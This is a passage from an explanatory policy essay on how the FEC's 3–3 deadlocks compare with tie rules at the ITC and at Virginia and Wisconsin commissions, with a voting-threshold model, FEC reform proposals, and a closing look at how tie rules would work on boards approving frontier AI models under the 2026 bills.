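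These events don't prove that Trump set out to disable the commission. It still had four members after he removed Weintraub, and it lost its quorum when Dickerson resigned. In October 2025 a White House official told NOTUS that the administration was still choosing candidates. Yet Trump could have prevented the lapse by nominating replacements promptly, and he had an interest in the outcome because the stalled complaints include one about his 2024 campaign and another, from the Campaign Legal Center, alleging that he illegally controls the super PAC MAGA Inc. They also include a conservative group's complaint against the Democratic representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, so the lapse has protected people in both parties.

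Democrats will have the same power when they take control of the Senate in January 2027, and could then refuse to confirm any Trump nominee. The Republican former commissioners who defended the bipartisan structure in November warned that Democrats could block Stow and Woodson "indefinitely", Greenwood reported.

Even if the Senate confirms the two nominees before then, the FEC will have only four members, and any one of them could end the quorum again by resigning.

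## Does it matter which side wins a tie?

The outcome the law sets for a tie matters as much as the even number of seats. When FEC commissioners split 3–3 on a complaint, nobody investigates. The US International Trade Commission (ITC) also has six members, with at most three from one party, but when they split 3–3 in an anti-dumping case, the side asking for action wins. In Virginia, a deadlock on a bipartisan redistricting commission passed the job to a court. By choosing the default, lawmakers decide whether a board will more often act when it shouldn't or fail to act when it should.

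### A tie that imposes import duties

The ITC helps decide when the United States may put extra duties on unfairly cheap imports. An American industry can complain that foreign companies are dumping, which means selling here below a fair price, or that a foreign government is subsidizing them. The Commerce Department decides whether the dumping or subsidy exists, and the ITC decides whether it has injured the industry or threatens to. If both decide yes, importers pay the duties.

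Federal law treats an evenly divided ITC vote in these cases as a finding of injury. Three of six votes are therefore enough to find injury, while a finding of no injury takes four, as *Tie Votes at the ITC* (2015), a post on a trade law blog, illustrates. In July 2015 the commissioners split 3–3 along party lines over car and light truck tires from China. The tie counted as a finding for the American industry, and *Tie Votes at the ITC and WTO* (2015) quotes a trade publication that called it a victory for the United Steelworkers union.

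The two commissions have similar origins. Congress created the ITC in 1916 as the Tariff Commission, after President Wilson asked for a nonpartisan body, and limited each party to three of its six seats. It began deciding injury in dumping cases in 1954. Four years later, senators proposed counting a tie or a failure to decide within three months as a finding of injury, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Antidumping Act, 1921* (1958). They wanted to give "additional strength to the law" and deter dumping. House and Senate negotiators kept the provision on ties and dropped the one on missed deadlines, according to the House of Representatives' *Antidumping Act, 1921* (1958).

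In 1958, Congress saw the risk of deadlock and decided which side would win a tie. The House committee's 1976 defense of the FEC's four-vote rule did not address ties.

Border Brokerage later challenged a finding against Canadian steel bars that rested on a tied vote, arguing that constitutional due process requires a majority. Judge Miller rejected the claim in *Border Brokerage Co. v. United States* (1981), pointing out that the Senate and the electoral college also depart from majority rule. He described the tie provision as one answer to the deadlocks that an even party split can cause, and noted that a 4–2 requirement would hardly make the law a stronger deterrent.

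The government told Miller's court about 30 tied votes under the old anti-dumping law. *Antidumping and Countervailing Duty Investigations*, Featherstone and Lyons's chapter in the agency's official history, counts 101 findings of injury and 117 findings of no injury under that law between 1954 and 1979. If each tie decided a separate investigation, ties produced almost a third of the industries' victories. Had ties counted against the industries, they would have won about 33 percent of the decided cases instead of 46 percent.

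### How far three votes can go

The ITC's default is especially strong because the commission adds together votes cast for different reasons. In a case about wind towers from China and Vietnam, two commissioners found that the imports had already injured American producers. A third found only a threat of future injury, and the other three found neither. Four of the six had therefore rejected the claim of present injury, but the commission counted the vote as a 3–3 tie and so as a finding for the industry. A federal appeals court upheld that count in *Siemens Energy, Inc. v. United States* (Newman, 2015), since the statute clearly calls for it. The split did help the importers, because with too few votes for present injury, the duties applied only to goods that arrived after the decision.

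Indonesia raised a reasonable objection to this part of the law in a 2015 complaint to the World Trade Organization. Trade agreements require governments to use "special care" when an industry claims a threat of injury that has not yet happened, and a tie hardly seems to meet that standard.

Vacancies at the ITC can also help the side that wants duties, whereas at the FEC they can only make action harder. In a case about stainless steel pipes from Sweden, the ITC first voted 3–2 against the American producers, and a court sent the case back. By then one commissioner from each side had left and one new member had arrived. *Trent Tube Div., Crucible Materials Corp. v. Avesta Sandvik Tube AB* records that the three who remained kept their original views and that the newcomer found injury. The new vote was 2–2, so the producers won.

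A tied vote can also keep a duty in place. Every five years the ITC reviews whether lifting a duty would probably lead to more injury, and the same tie rule applies. On a full commission, three commissioners can therefore impose or keep a duty, but it takes four to find that the industry no longer needs it. Featherstone and Lyons count 994 reviews from fiscal year 1980 to 2014. The duties stayed in 629 of them, and the ITC voted to end them in 127.

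Ikenson (2015), writing for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free trade, complained after the tire decision that "tie votes go to the protectionists". He is right, and importers get little protection at the earlier stage, where the Commerce Department finds dumping in more than 90 percent of cases. But a default that favors action matters less when commissioners are willing to vote no, and ITC commissioners often are. Over the same 35 years, the ITC ruled for the industry in 738 new cases and against it in 686, while the rest ended early.

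Importers who lose on a tie can also have a judge review whether substantial evidence supports the prevailing commissioners' findings. Those commissioners cannot avoid review by citing their discretion, as FEC commissioners often can. *U.S. Court of International Trade Decisions Reviewing Determinations* (Lyons 2009) covers 226 court rulings from 1980 to mid-2008. Judges sent cases back to the ITC almost twice as often after a tie as after a unanimous decision. Tied cases are probably harder, so this does not prove that the tie rule produces bad decisions. In two of the tied cases that judges sent back, over brass and industrial belts, the ITC again found injury, by votes of 4–2 and 5–1.

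### Other defaults at the same commission

The ITC has a different default when an industry seeks temporary protection from a surge of imports without alleging unfair trade. If the commissioners tie in these "safeguard" cases, the President may treat either side's conclusion as the commission's, according to the U.S. Code's *Organization of Commission*. This makes some sense because the President decides what protection to give anyway. In *Corus Group v. International Trade Commission*, an appeals court treated a vote on tin mill steel as a tie and left the President's tariffs in place.

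The same section of the Code lets the ITC open an investigation within its power if half of the commissioners who vote are in favor, whereas half of the FEC's commissioners can prevent one. The section also sets the ITC's quorum at a majority of the commissioners in office, so empty seats do not shut the agency down.

That may make leaving the seats empty less tempting. *Trade Newsletter July 2026* (International Trade Insights, 2026) reports that the Senate filled five of the six by voice vote on July 16, 2026. President Trump's nominees included at least one Democrat, and the ITC now has three members from each party. At the time of the vote, his two FEC nominees, both Republicans, had been waiting five months for a hearing.

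### Virginia's deadlock went to a court

In November 2020, Virginians voted by about two to one to have a bipartisan commission draw election districts. It had eight Republicans and eight Democrats, some of them legislators and some ordinary citizens. The legislature could accept or reject the commission's maps but not amend them. If the process failed, the Supreme Court of Virginia had to draw the districts.

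Virginia's redistricting commission failed the first time and, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *2021 Redistricting Timeline*, "never came close to agreement". It had hired a Republican consultant and a Democratic one, who offered competing plans that the members could not or would not reconcile. The court took over after the commission missed its deadlines.

The court also used one expert from each party. According to Ballotpedia News' *Congressional redistricting authority passes to Virginia Supreme Court* (2021), party leaders had each nominated three candidates. On November 19, the court chose one from each list, appointing Sean Trende, a Republican nominee, and Bernard Grofman, a Democratic one. In a memo quoted in The Virginia Star's *Virginia Supreme Court Redistricting Map Drafts Shake Up Incumbents*, they wrote that they had agreed on "almost all issues" from the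 start and settled the rest amicably. The Supreme Court of Virginia (2021) unanimously approved their maps on December 28. The Virginia Public Access Project judged that the maps had disadvantaged only incumbents, many of whom now shared a district with a colleague.

Both pairs of experts had ties to the two parties, but the second pair, Trende and Grofman, worked for the court. They wrote that their duty was to the court and the state's residents, not to the parties that had nominated them. Neither could hope to protect a party's incumbents by disagreeing, because seven justices would then choose.

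The arrangement had a weakness, because a party that expects the fallback body to favor it has less reason to compromise. During the impasse, the Virginia Public Access Project noted in *Redistricting and the Virginia Supreme Court* that many of the justices had won their seats while Republicans controlled the legislature. Nothing in the record proves that Virginia's Republicans deadlocked on purpose, and the final maps gave them no obvious reward, but such a default works only if neither side can predict that it will win.

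Redistricting also has a natural deadline, because the state cannot hold the next election without districts. The FEC faces no similar pressure to resolve a complaint. If the commissioners do nothing, the five-year limit for seeking penalties eventually passes.

### Wisconsin's commissioners voted around the default

The Government Accountability Board, whose members were former judges, once oversaw Wisconsin's elections. In 2015 Republican legislators replaced it with two bipartisan commissions. WPR, the state's public radio network, reports that the legislators were unhappy with the board's part in an investigation of conservative groups and Governor Scott Walker's campaign. The board had replaced an elections agency that Republicans also disliked.

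Like the FEC, the new Wisconsin Elections Commission has six members, half of them Republican appointees and half Democratic, and needs four votes to act. Legislators who thought the old board had been too aggressive replaced it with a commission that either party's appointees could block.

In June 2023 the commissioners had to decide whether to reappoint Meagan Wolfe, the state's nonpartisan elections administrator, whom many Republicans wanted to remove over the 2020 presidential election. The three Republicans voted to reappoint her and the three Democrats abstained. These votes seem backward, but a reappointment would have gone to the state Senate, where the Republican majority could have rejected Wolfe and forced her out. Because reappointment needed four votes and got only three, the Senate had no nomination to reject, and Wolfe stayed in office.

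The Democrats said they had no authority to fill a job that was not vacant. The year before, the state Supreme Court had decided a dispute over a Walker appointee who had declined to leave office. A judge later ruled that Wolfe was legally holding the position, WPR reported. If the default had been that an administrator must leave when reappointment fails, both sides would presumably have voted the other way.

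The same commission quickly broke a deadlock in 2020. The commissioners split 3–3 over mailing absentee ballot request forms to voters during the pandemic, then voted 6–0 a week later to send forms to 2.7 million people, according to UpNorthNews. Doing nothing had become unattractive to both parties after a badly run election that April. FEC commissioners who oppose enforcement seldom face that pressure, because the default outcome, a closed case, is the one they want.

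| Board | Composition | What happens after a tie |
|---|---|---|
| FEC, on a complaint | Six members, at most three per party | No investigation |
| ITC, on dumping or subsidies | Six members, at most three per party | Finding of injury, which leads to duties |
| ITC, on safeguards | The same six members | The President may adopt either side's finding |
| Virginia Redistricting Commission | Eight Republicans, eight Democrats | The state Supreme Court draws the maps |
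| Wisconsin Elections Commission | Three appointees from each party | Existing arrangements continue |

### The mathematics of a voting threshold

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the general trade-off in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). In their model, a committee considers good and bad projects. Each member judges every project and sometimes makes a mistake. The committee approves a project if at least *k* of its *n* members favor it. Raising *k* stops more bad projects but also more good ones. The threshold should be higher when the projects are worse on average, or when approving a bad one does more harm relative to rejecting a good one.

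Suppose six members each judge correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of one another, and four must agree. A good proposal passes if four, five or six of them recognize it as good. Adding the chances of those three results gives

15 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2² + 6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2 + 0.8⁶ = 0.901,

where 15 and 6 are the number of ways to choose which four or five members are right. The committee therefore approves 90.1 percent of good proposals. Each member wrongly favors a bad proposal 20 percent of the time, so swapping 0.8 and 0.2 gives the chance that a bad one passes, which is 1.7 percent.

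The table compares this with a five-member board that decides by majority and a six-member board where a tie is enough, as at the ITC. The last two columns assume instead that the members vote as two party blocs, each of which is right 80 percent of the time. On the five-member board, one bloc has three seats and always wins.

| Votes needed | Good approved, independent members | Bad approved, independent members | Good approved, party blocs | Bad approved, party blocs |
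|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of six | 90.1% | 1.7% | 64% | 4% |
| Three of five | 94.2% | 5.8% | 80% | 20% |
| Three of six | 98.3% | 9.9% | 96% | 36% |

If independent members consider 100 good proposals and 100 bad ones, all three boards make about 11.6 mistakes on average. The four-of-six board wrongly rejects 9.9 good proposals and approves 1.7 bad ones. The three-of-six board does the reverse, rejecting 1.7 good proposals and approving 9.9 bad ones, and the five-member board makes 5.8 mistakes of each kind. The boards are therefore equally accurate when good and bad proposals are equally common.

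The two six-member boards differ only in how they treat a 3–3 vote. Six independent members tie 8.2 percent of the time, whether the proposal is good or bad, because three members are right and three are wrong either way. A tie is therefore no evidence about the merits, and the designer has to decide before anyone votes which side wins one.

The answer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on what share of proposals are good. If approving a bad proposal does three times as much harm as rejecting a good one, a tie should count as approval only when more than three-quarters of the proposals are good. If the two mistakes are equally harmful and half the proposals are good, the tie rule doesn't affect the total harm.

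The tie rule matters more when members vote in two blocs, because the board then has only two opinions, however many members it has. The default decides the 32 percent of votes on which the blocs disagree, up from a twelfth without bloc voting. The board makes 40 mistakes in 200 proposals under all three arrangements. Requiring both blocs to agree still limits approvals to 4 percent of bad proposals, but the board then rejects more than a third of good ones.

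Empty seats make each board more likely to reach its default outcome. With four independent members left, a board using the FEC's rule approves 41 percent of good proposals and 0.2 percent of bad ones. Under the ITC's rule, where two of the four votes are enough, it approves 97 percent of good proposals and 18 percent of bad ones.

### Permission to start and orders to stop

A four-of-six rule can be very cautious or very lax, depending on what the members are voting to do. Based on the figures for independent members, a board that had to license medicines before anyone could sell them would license 1.7 percent of the unsafe ones it considered and keep 9.9 percent of the safe ones off the market. Keeping safe medicines off the market harms patients, but most of the board's mistakes would be on the side of safety.

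Now suppose companies can sell medicines without a license, and the same board votes on whether to ban them. Its members are just as competent as before and still need four votes to act. The board bans 90.1 percent of unsafe medicines, so 9.9 percent stay on sale, almost six times as many as under licensing. It wrongly bans 1.7 percent of safe ones. If the members vote in party blocs, 4 percent of unsafe medicines reach patients under licensing and 36 percent under the ban system.

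FEC enforcement works like the ban system in that a campaign or nonprofit can spend its money first, and four commissioners must then agree before the agency investigates or seeks a penalty. Requiring four votes reduces the risk of pursuing unfounded accusations but makes it harder to stop violations. If a tie instead let a case go forward, as some reformers propose, the share of unfounded cases that proceed would rise from 4 to 36 percent under the bloc assumption.

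A campaign does not need an advisory opinion to act, so a tie does not stop it from going ahead, even though the opinion looks more like a license. The four-vote rule makes a board cautious only if the activity has to wait for the board's approval. For a board that would authorize AI systems, the first question to settle is whether the systems would have to wait.

ITC cases can also lead to orders that restrict companies, but Congress made a tie at the ITC count in favor of imposing duties. It accepted more duties on harmless imports in order to protect more American industries from injury. Political parties have less at stake in a dispute over steel pipes than in an investigation of a presidential candidate, so Congress had less reason to fear letting three commissioners decide a case.

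### When members do not judge independently

Real commissioners usually fall somewhere between six independent judges and two perfectly disciplined blocs. Aquilante (2016), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians*, studied 3,983 votes that individual ITC commissioners cast in final anti-dumping decisions between 1980 and 2010. Overall, 64 percent of the votes favored duties. Democratic appointees were more likely than Republican ones to vote for duties, by roughly 8 to 21 percentage points depending on the statistical model. Commissioners were also more likely to vote for duties when the industry was a major employer in the home state of a senator from their own party who sat on the trade subcommittee. Party clearly matters at the ITC, but the gap between Democratic and Republican appointees leaves a lot of room for agreement.

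The FEC's commissioners divide more sharply in contested cases, so its results are probably closer to the bloc columns than the independent ones. Even the bloc columns may overstate the FEC's performance, because they are based on the assumption that each bloc looks at the merits and is right four times out of five. If one bloc opposes every enforcement motion, a four-of-six board approves nothing, however strong the case or skilled the other bloc. The ITC's default has the opposite weakness, since a bloc that always votes for duties would get them every time.

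Members can also make the same mistake for reasons unrelated to party. ITC commissioners get most of their information from a single staff report, and FEC commissioners vote on the General Counsel's analysis of a complaint. If the report or analysis leaves out an important fact, all six members may make the same error. In the extreme case where every member follows the document, six members are no better than one, and a higher voting threshold prevents no errors. Giving members separate access to evidence might then help more than changing the voting rule.

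The calculation also assumes that there is a correct answer. That is reasonable when the question is whether a campaign received a particular check, but less so when the commissioners disagree about what "major purpose" means, because no one can measure how often a commissioner is right about a disputed reading of the law. In such cases the voting threshold mostly determines whose interpretation prevails.

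Finally, Sah and Stiglitz's committee votes once on each project, while real boards can bargain. Wisconsin's commissioners went from 3–3 to 6–0 on the ballot forms in just a week. The default affects that bargaining too. An FEC commissioner who wants a penalty may have to accept a small one, because the alternative is usually none. Under the ITC's default, the commissioner who opposed the penalty would have to make concessions.

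## Which reforms would end the deadlocks, and at what cost?

Most proposals to end deadlock would let a single administrator, an independent commissioner, the agency's lawyers or a federal judge decide the cases on which commissioners now split 3–3. An administrator or an independent commissioner would resolve the most cases, but a President who chose a loyal appointee could then turn enforcement against the other party. The safest change is probably to let the staff open investigations unless a majority of commissioners objects, because an investigation cannot by itself produce a penalty. Congress has enacted none of these proposals, and the main FEC bills that advanced in 2026 did not change the six seats.

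| Proposal | What a 3–3 case would become | Who gains power | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single administrator | One official decides whether to pursue it | The administrator and the President | The other party has no vote |
| Five commissioners | The fifth commissioner decides | The President, who picks the fifth | An "independent" who always sides with one party |
| Staff recommendation stands | An investigation, if the staff recommended one | The General Counsel | A partisan General Counsel, or none |
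| Courts break ties | A judge decides what the law means | Judges, and complainants who sue | Years of delay |
| Congress clarifies the law | Commissioners have less to disagree about | Congress | Congress cannot agree either |

### A single administrator

A task force called Project FEC made the most drastic proposal in the Democracy 21 Education Fund's *No Bark, No Bite, No Point* (2002). Its 14 members wanted to replace the FEC with a new agency under one administrator. Judges within the agency, called administrative law judges, would help decide cases. The agency could order violators to stop and could fine them without suing, whereas the FEC must sue to collect a penalty when settlement talks fail. The accused could go to court. If the administrator declined to act, a complainant would have a limited right to sue the alleged violator.

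In 2003 four members of Congress proposed a three-person "Federal Election Administration". One Republican and one Democrat would serve six-year terms alongside a powerful chairman with a ten-year term. Ellen Weintraub, the Democrat who then chaired the FEC, attacked the bill in Roll Call's *FEC Reform Would Enshrine Partisanship*. She expected the chairman to come from the President's party, which would then win every disputed vote 2–1. Two members would also make a quorum, so they could meet without the third.

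Weintraub also pointed out that the 2003 bill would have let members stay for only a year after their terms expired, so a "mischievous president" could leave the other party's seat empty. An empty seat at the FEC makes it harder for anyone to act because action requires four votes, but under the bill it would have removed the only member from the other party.

The bill tried to keep politics out by barring anyone who had recently been a candidate, party official or party lawyer. But Congress cannot predict how people will vote from their past jobs. Weintraub noted that of the three newest FEC commissioners, only Bradley Smith would have qualified, and reformers disliked him more than any other commissioner.

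Weintraub defended the even split in 2003, when by her count fewer than 3 percent of the commissioners' votes since 1993 had ended in ties. Deadlocks have since become far more common, so the even split does more harm now than it did then. But her warnings about a one-party majority still apply.

The Supreme Court has also made a single administrator riskier. Project FEC wanted the new agency to be independent of the executive branch, but in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Court held that Congress could not protect the sole director of a powerful enforcement agency from removal by the President. An administrator whom the President can fire would be poorly placed to investigate the President's campaign. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the government seeks civil penalties. That ruling may not extend to campaign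 finance, but respondents would surely argue that it does.

### Five commissioners, one of them independent

The For the People Act (H.R. 1), a Democratic bill on voting, ethics and campaign finance, passed the House in 2019 and again in 2021. It would have cut the FEC to five members, with no more than two from the same party. Major decisions would have needed three votes, so the fifth commissioner would have settled any split between two Republicans and two Democrats.

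The President would also have chosen the chair, who would have managed the agency. Two former commissioners, Trevor Potter, who held a Republican seat, and Ann Ravel, who held a Democratic one, defended the plan in a letter from the Campaign Legal Center (2021). They compared it with the structure of other regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission.

The Brennan Center for Justice would go further and reserve the fifth seat for a political independent. The appointee could not have belonged to, donated to or represented either major party or its candidates for at least five years before the appointment. The center suggests former judges, law enforcement officials or senior FEC staff. The independent would serve for four years, so that every new President could choose one.

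How much a fifth vote helps depends on whether that commissioner thinks independently. Suppose again that each party's bloc judges a case correctly 80 percent of the time. Under the four-vote rule, 64 percent of good cases and 4 percent of bad ones go forward. An equally accurate independent, whose mistakes are unrelated to either bloc's, would raise those figures to 89.6 and 10.4 percent. An independent who always follows one bloc would make them 80 and 20 percent, the same as if that party decided alone.

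### Could a President capture the fifth seat?

Nine former commissioners, all from Republican seats, told congressional leaders in 2021 that the five-member commission was designed for "partisan control". An article in 19FortyFive, which quotes their letter, warns that if the President finds a "cooperative independent", the commission can override the other party 3–2 at any time.

Potter and Ravel answered that no party could act alone, because three votes would always have to include an independent or a member of another party. This is formally true, but the third vote could come from an independent without the other party's agreement. A President could look for someone like Steven Walther, the self-described independent who often voted with the Democrats.

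The Brennan Center concedes that most Presidents would pick independents who broadly share their views, and considers this reasonable as long as they do not use the commission against their opponents. It adds that a President can already appoint a sympathetic independent. But doing so now means giving away a seat that by custom belongs to the other party, and people would notice. On a five-seat commission, the President would be expected to appoint an independent every few years.

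To make the commission harder to capture, H.R. 1 included a "blue-ribbon" panel to recommend candidates. Its list would become public when the President sent a name to the Senate. The President could ignore the list, but Potter and Ravel expected publicity to create pressure to explain why. The Brennan Center would require the panel to include members of both parties, ideally chosen by the parties' leaders in Congress.

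Publicity did not stop Trump from passing over the Democratic leaders' choice in 2026. A panel would help most if the Senate were willing to reject a nominee who was not on the panel's list.

Empty seats would be a problem here too. If three votes are enough, the President's two commissioners and a friendly independent could presumably run the FEC while both of the other party's seats are vacant. The Brennan Center's proposal would make this easier by limiting how long commissioners can stay after their terms end, probably to a year or two. It has good reason to propose the limit, because a commissioner whom the President can replace at any time is less independent. Congress could prevent one-sided control by requiring a member of each party to be present for a vote, but then either party could shut the commission down by staying away.

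Potter's own 2025 argument for leaving the FEC without a quorum also supports the critics, because Trump could have used a five-member commission more easily than an evenly divided one.

### Letting the staff's recommendation stand

H.R. 1 would also have let the General Counsel's recommendation on whether to find reason to believe take effect unless a majority of commissioners voted to overrule it. After an investigation, the commissioners would have had 30 days to approve or reject the staff's recommendation on probable cause.

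Congress could keep all six seats and require the FEC to investigate after a 3–3 vote if the General Counsel had recommended it. Under this rule, the FEC would have investigated the American Action Network in 2014, and it might have found out whether Murray Energy pressed its employees to donate.

According to the Brennan Center, virtually all enforcement deadlocks occur at this first vote, so a change there would address most of the deadlocks. Respondents would keep considerable protection. As Potter and Ravel point out, the FEC would still need either the respondent's consent or a court judgment to impose a penalty. An investigation is expensive even for someone who has done nothing wrong, but the staff would have to find the complaint credible before one could begin.

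The rule could also help people who face weak complaints. If the staff recommended dismissal, three commissioners could no longer keep the case open. The Brennan Center says that wrongly accused people often wait a year or more for the FEC to clear them.

A President's allies could try to control the staff. Under H.R. 1, three of the five commissioners could have hired the General Counsel. The President's two commissioners and a friendly independent could therefore have chosen the person whose recommendations would stand by default.

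The Brennan Center proposes a better arrangement, with a separate enforcement director who would need votes from at least one Republican and one Democratic commissioner and would have to win reappointment every four years. The director would decide whether to investigate, but the commissioners could overrule that decision by majority vote within two weeks. They would have to publish their reasons within 30 days. They would also have a week to stop a subpoena. The commissioners would still decide whether to settle or sue, and would have to vote within 45 days of receiving the director's recommendation.

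But if both parties must approve the director, either can keep the post empty. By 2019 the FEC had gone more than five years without a permanent General Counsel. Congress would need to say who acts as director during a vacancy.

This reform would produce more facts but would not resolve what the law means. If a settlement or lawsuit still required four votes, more cases could deadlock after the investigation, as the case of the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity did. Even so, the public would learn what had happened, and a judge reviewing the dismissal would have evidence to consider.

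### Letting judges break the tie

Law scholar Dan Tokaji wants to keep three commissioners on each side. In an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, he argues that an odd-numbered commission would let the dominant party use the law against its main competitor. He would instead have federal courts stop deferring to the commissioners who block a case. After a 3–3 vote, a complainant could sue and a judge would decide what the law requires.

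The end of *Chevron* has already strengthened judicial review somewhat, but commissioners can still avoid review by citing prosecutorial discretion. The Brennan Center suggests that Congress allow full judicial review of any dismissal in which the violation exceeds $50,000, whatever reasons the commissioners give. The New Models case, which involved about $3.1 million, would have qualified. The center would also let both the complainant and the accused sue if the FEC had not acted within a year. At present only the complainant can sue over a delay, even though an unresolved accusation can also hurt the accused.

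Courts break ties slowly, as CREW's long dispute over the American Action Network shows. They can act only when someone with standing sues, and they cannot write a missing regulation or give a campaign an advisory opinion before an election. Tokaji's plan would therefore do more to settle disputed law than to punish violations promptly.

Judges serve for life, so they do not depend on party leaders for another term, but Presidents choose them too. In both *New Models* and the Rick Scott case, two Trump appointees refused to review a dismissal based partly on discretion, and an Obama appointee dissented. But Chief Judge Srinivasan, whom Obama appointed, wrote the decision that ended the citizen suit against 45Committee. A party that disliked the courts' rulings could still accuse the judges of bias, as it now accuses the commissioners.

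### Boards in New York and Los Angeles

Some cities have avoided an even party split. New York City's Campaign Finance Board has five members. The mayor and the speaker of the city council each appoint two, who cannot both belong to the same party, and the mayor chooses the chair after consulting the speaker. In Los Angeles, five elected officials each appoint one member of the City Ethics Commission.

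Project FEC called the New York board and the Los Angeles commission two of the country's most highly regarded campaign finance enforcers. But its 14 members included the New York board's executive director, a former executive director of the Los Angeles commission and the man who had chaired the body that designed the Los Angeles commission. Their praise shows little more than that experienced people thought an odd-numbered board could work. A real test would be to count how often each board resolved contested cases and check whether it treated candidates of different parties alike.

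The cities' model would be hard to apply to the FEC even if its record were excellent. Both cities divide the appointments among several officials, so no single politician picks a majority, but after *Buckley*, Congress cannot give its own leaders a share of the FEC appointments. The cities also give public money to candidates who join their financing programs and can withhold it from those who break the rules, but most congressional candidates receive no such money.

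Nor does a nonpartisan structure guarantee that a board will survive, as the fate of Wisconsin's board of former judges shows.

### Keeping six seats and clarifying the law

Defenders of the FEC prefer to keep its current structure. Bradley Smith told a Senate committee that the Senate version of H.R. 1 would put a "historically bipartisan" agency under effective partisan control. If commissioners mainly disagree about what the law covers, Congress can settle the question itself, for example by setting the share of a group's spending that must go to campaigns before the group has to register as a political committee. The higher the threshold, the fewer groups would be subject to disclosure, but a threshold at any level would give commissioners less to argue about.

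Congress has recently tried to settle narrower questions by statute. The FEC had concluded that FECA's ban on foreign money did not cover ballot initiatives unless they appeared to be linked to a candidate. In a 2026 U.S. House debate, the Democrat Joseph Morelle and the Republican committee chairman, Bryan Steil, both supported the Stop Foreign Funds in Elections Act, which would close that gap. The bill had reached the Senate by July 14, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *Legislation* page. The same page lists a Senate bill to clarify that FECA's ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers AI-generated content. The commissioners chose not to write a regulation on that question in 2024.

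Clarifying the law works best when the parties already agree, as they do about foreign money. They disagree about how much nonprofits should disclose, which is why the commissioners deadlock over it. A clearer law also doesn't guarantee enforcement, as the deadlocks over donors who hid behind companies show.

Congress also leaves many details to the FEC, which needs four votes to settle them. According to Potter and Ravel, the commissioners could not agree for eight years on how to update rules that mention telegrams, typewriters and magnetic diskettes. The U.S. House's *Campaign Finance Transparency Act* (2026), a bill from Steil, would, as introduced, tighten checks on credit card donations and require the FEC to write regulations within 90 days. The new rules would not apply until 90 days after the FEC issued them, so three commissioners, or a missing quorum, could also keep these rules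 from ever taking effect. A committee sent an amended version of the bill to the full House in July.

### Why Congress has not changed the structure

Party leaders would have to vote to give up influence over the commission. Potter and Ravel cite a former chief of staff to Mitch McConnell, the longtime Senate Republican leader, who recalled that McConnell personally interviewed every potential FEC appointee. The chief of staff knew of no other agency for which McConnell did this.

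In 2021 McConnell came to a committee meeting to defend the six-member commission. Democrats defeated his amendment, according to Fox News' *Dems defeat McConnell amendment to sweeping election bill*, but the committee tied 9–9 on the bill itself. That June, the full Senate split 50–50 on whether to begin debate, ten votes short of the 60 required. The FEC provisions were a small part of the nearly 800-page bill, so its failure does not prove that they would have failed alone.

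These reforms have not done better as standalone bills, however. H.R. 1 borrowed its FEC plan from an older bill with sponsors in both parties. The U.S. House's *Restoring Integrity to America's Elections Act* (2024), sponsored by Democrat Derek Kilmer and Republican Brian Fitzpatrick, revived the five-seat plan. The Senate version had two Democratic sponsors and no Republicans, according to LegiScan's *US SB3844* (2024). Neither bill got out of committee before that Congress ended.

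The bills that moved in 2026 were more modest. Morelle, Steil and two colleagues introduced *H.R. 8738* (2026) in the U.S. House. It deals with electronic filing and would let political committees pay by means other than check. It too had reached the Senate by mid-July. Even Issue One, which had supported the five-seat plan, emphasized other goals in *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, its statement on the December vote to fill two seats. It asked Congress for donor disclosure, rules for digital advertisements and a ban on foreign money.

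Reformers have a new opportunity because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Fred Wertheimer, who managed Project FEC, wants the new House majority to pass H.R. 1 early in 2027 (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog urges new House majority to pass H.R. 1 democracy bill*, 2026). But Senate Republicans can filibuster the bill, and Trump can veto it. *The Clean House Compact* (Bonica and Grumbach, 2026) instead recommends reforms that House Democrats can adopt without legislation, the President's signature or Republican votes.

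Democrats also have a reason to hesitate over the five-seat plan, because Trump would choose both the chair and the independent if it took effect in 2027. The party out of the White House has the most to fear from an odd-numbered commission. Congress could reduce that fear by delaying the change until after the next presidential election, since neither party can be sure now who would make the first appointments.

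## What would the FEC's rule do on a board that authorizes AI decisions?

On a board with the FEC's rule, any three of the six members could block a motion. If a new AI model needed the board's permission for release, a deadlock would keep it off the market, but a deadlock over shutting down a dangerous model already in use would leave it running. The main AI bills in Congress in December 2026 would give these decisions to the Commerce Department instead of a bipartisan board. A department can act faster, but it doesn't need agreement from anyone in the other party.

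### Who would decide under the bills of 2026?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, that members of Congress had written by early December. None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

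Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Under the act, a developer would need a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model, and the regulator would rely on independent organizations to check the model. If the regulator reached no decision, the developer would still lack approval, so the model would presumably stay unreleased. If a clause made approval automatic after a deadline, the developer could release the model once the deadline passed without a decision.

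The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If the Secretary did nothing, a model that met the standards could presumably be released.

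The draft also provides for emergency orders. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, one of the draft's two Democratic sponsors, describes a power to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". The Secretary would get this power almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim considers this delay the bill's biggest problem.

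The FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. Under its July version, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threshold was a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, through specified routes such as a cyberattack or a loss of control.

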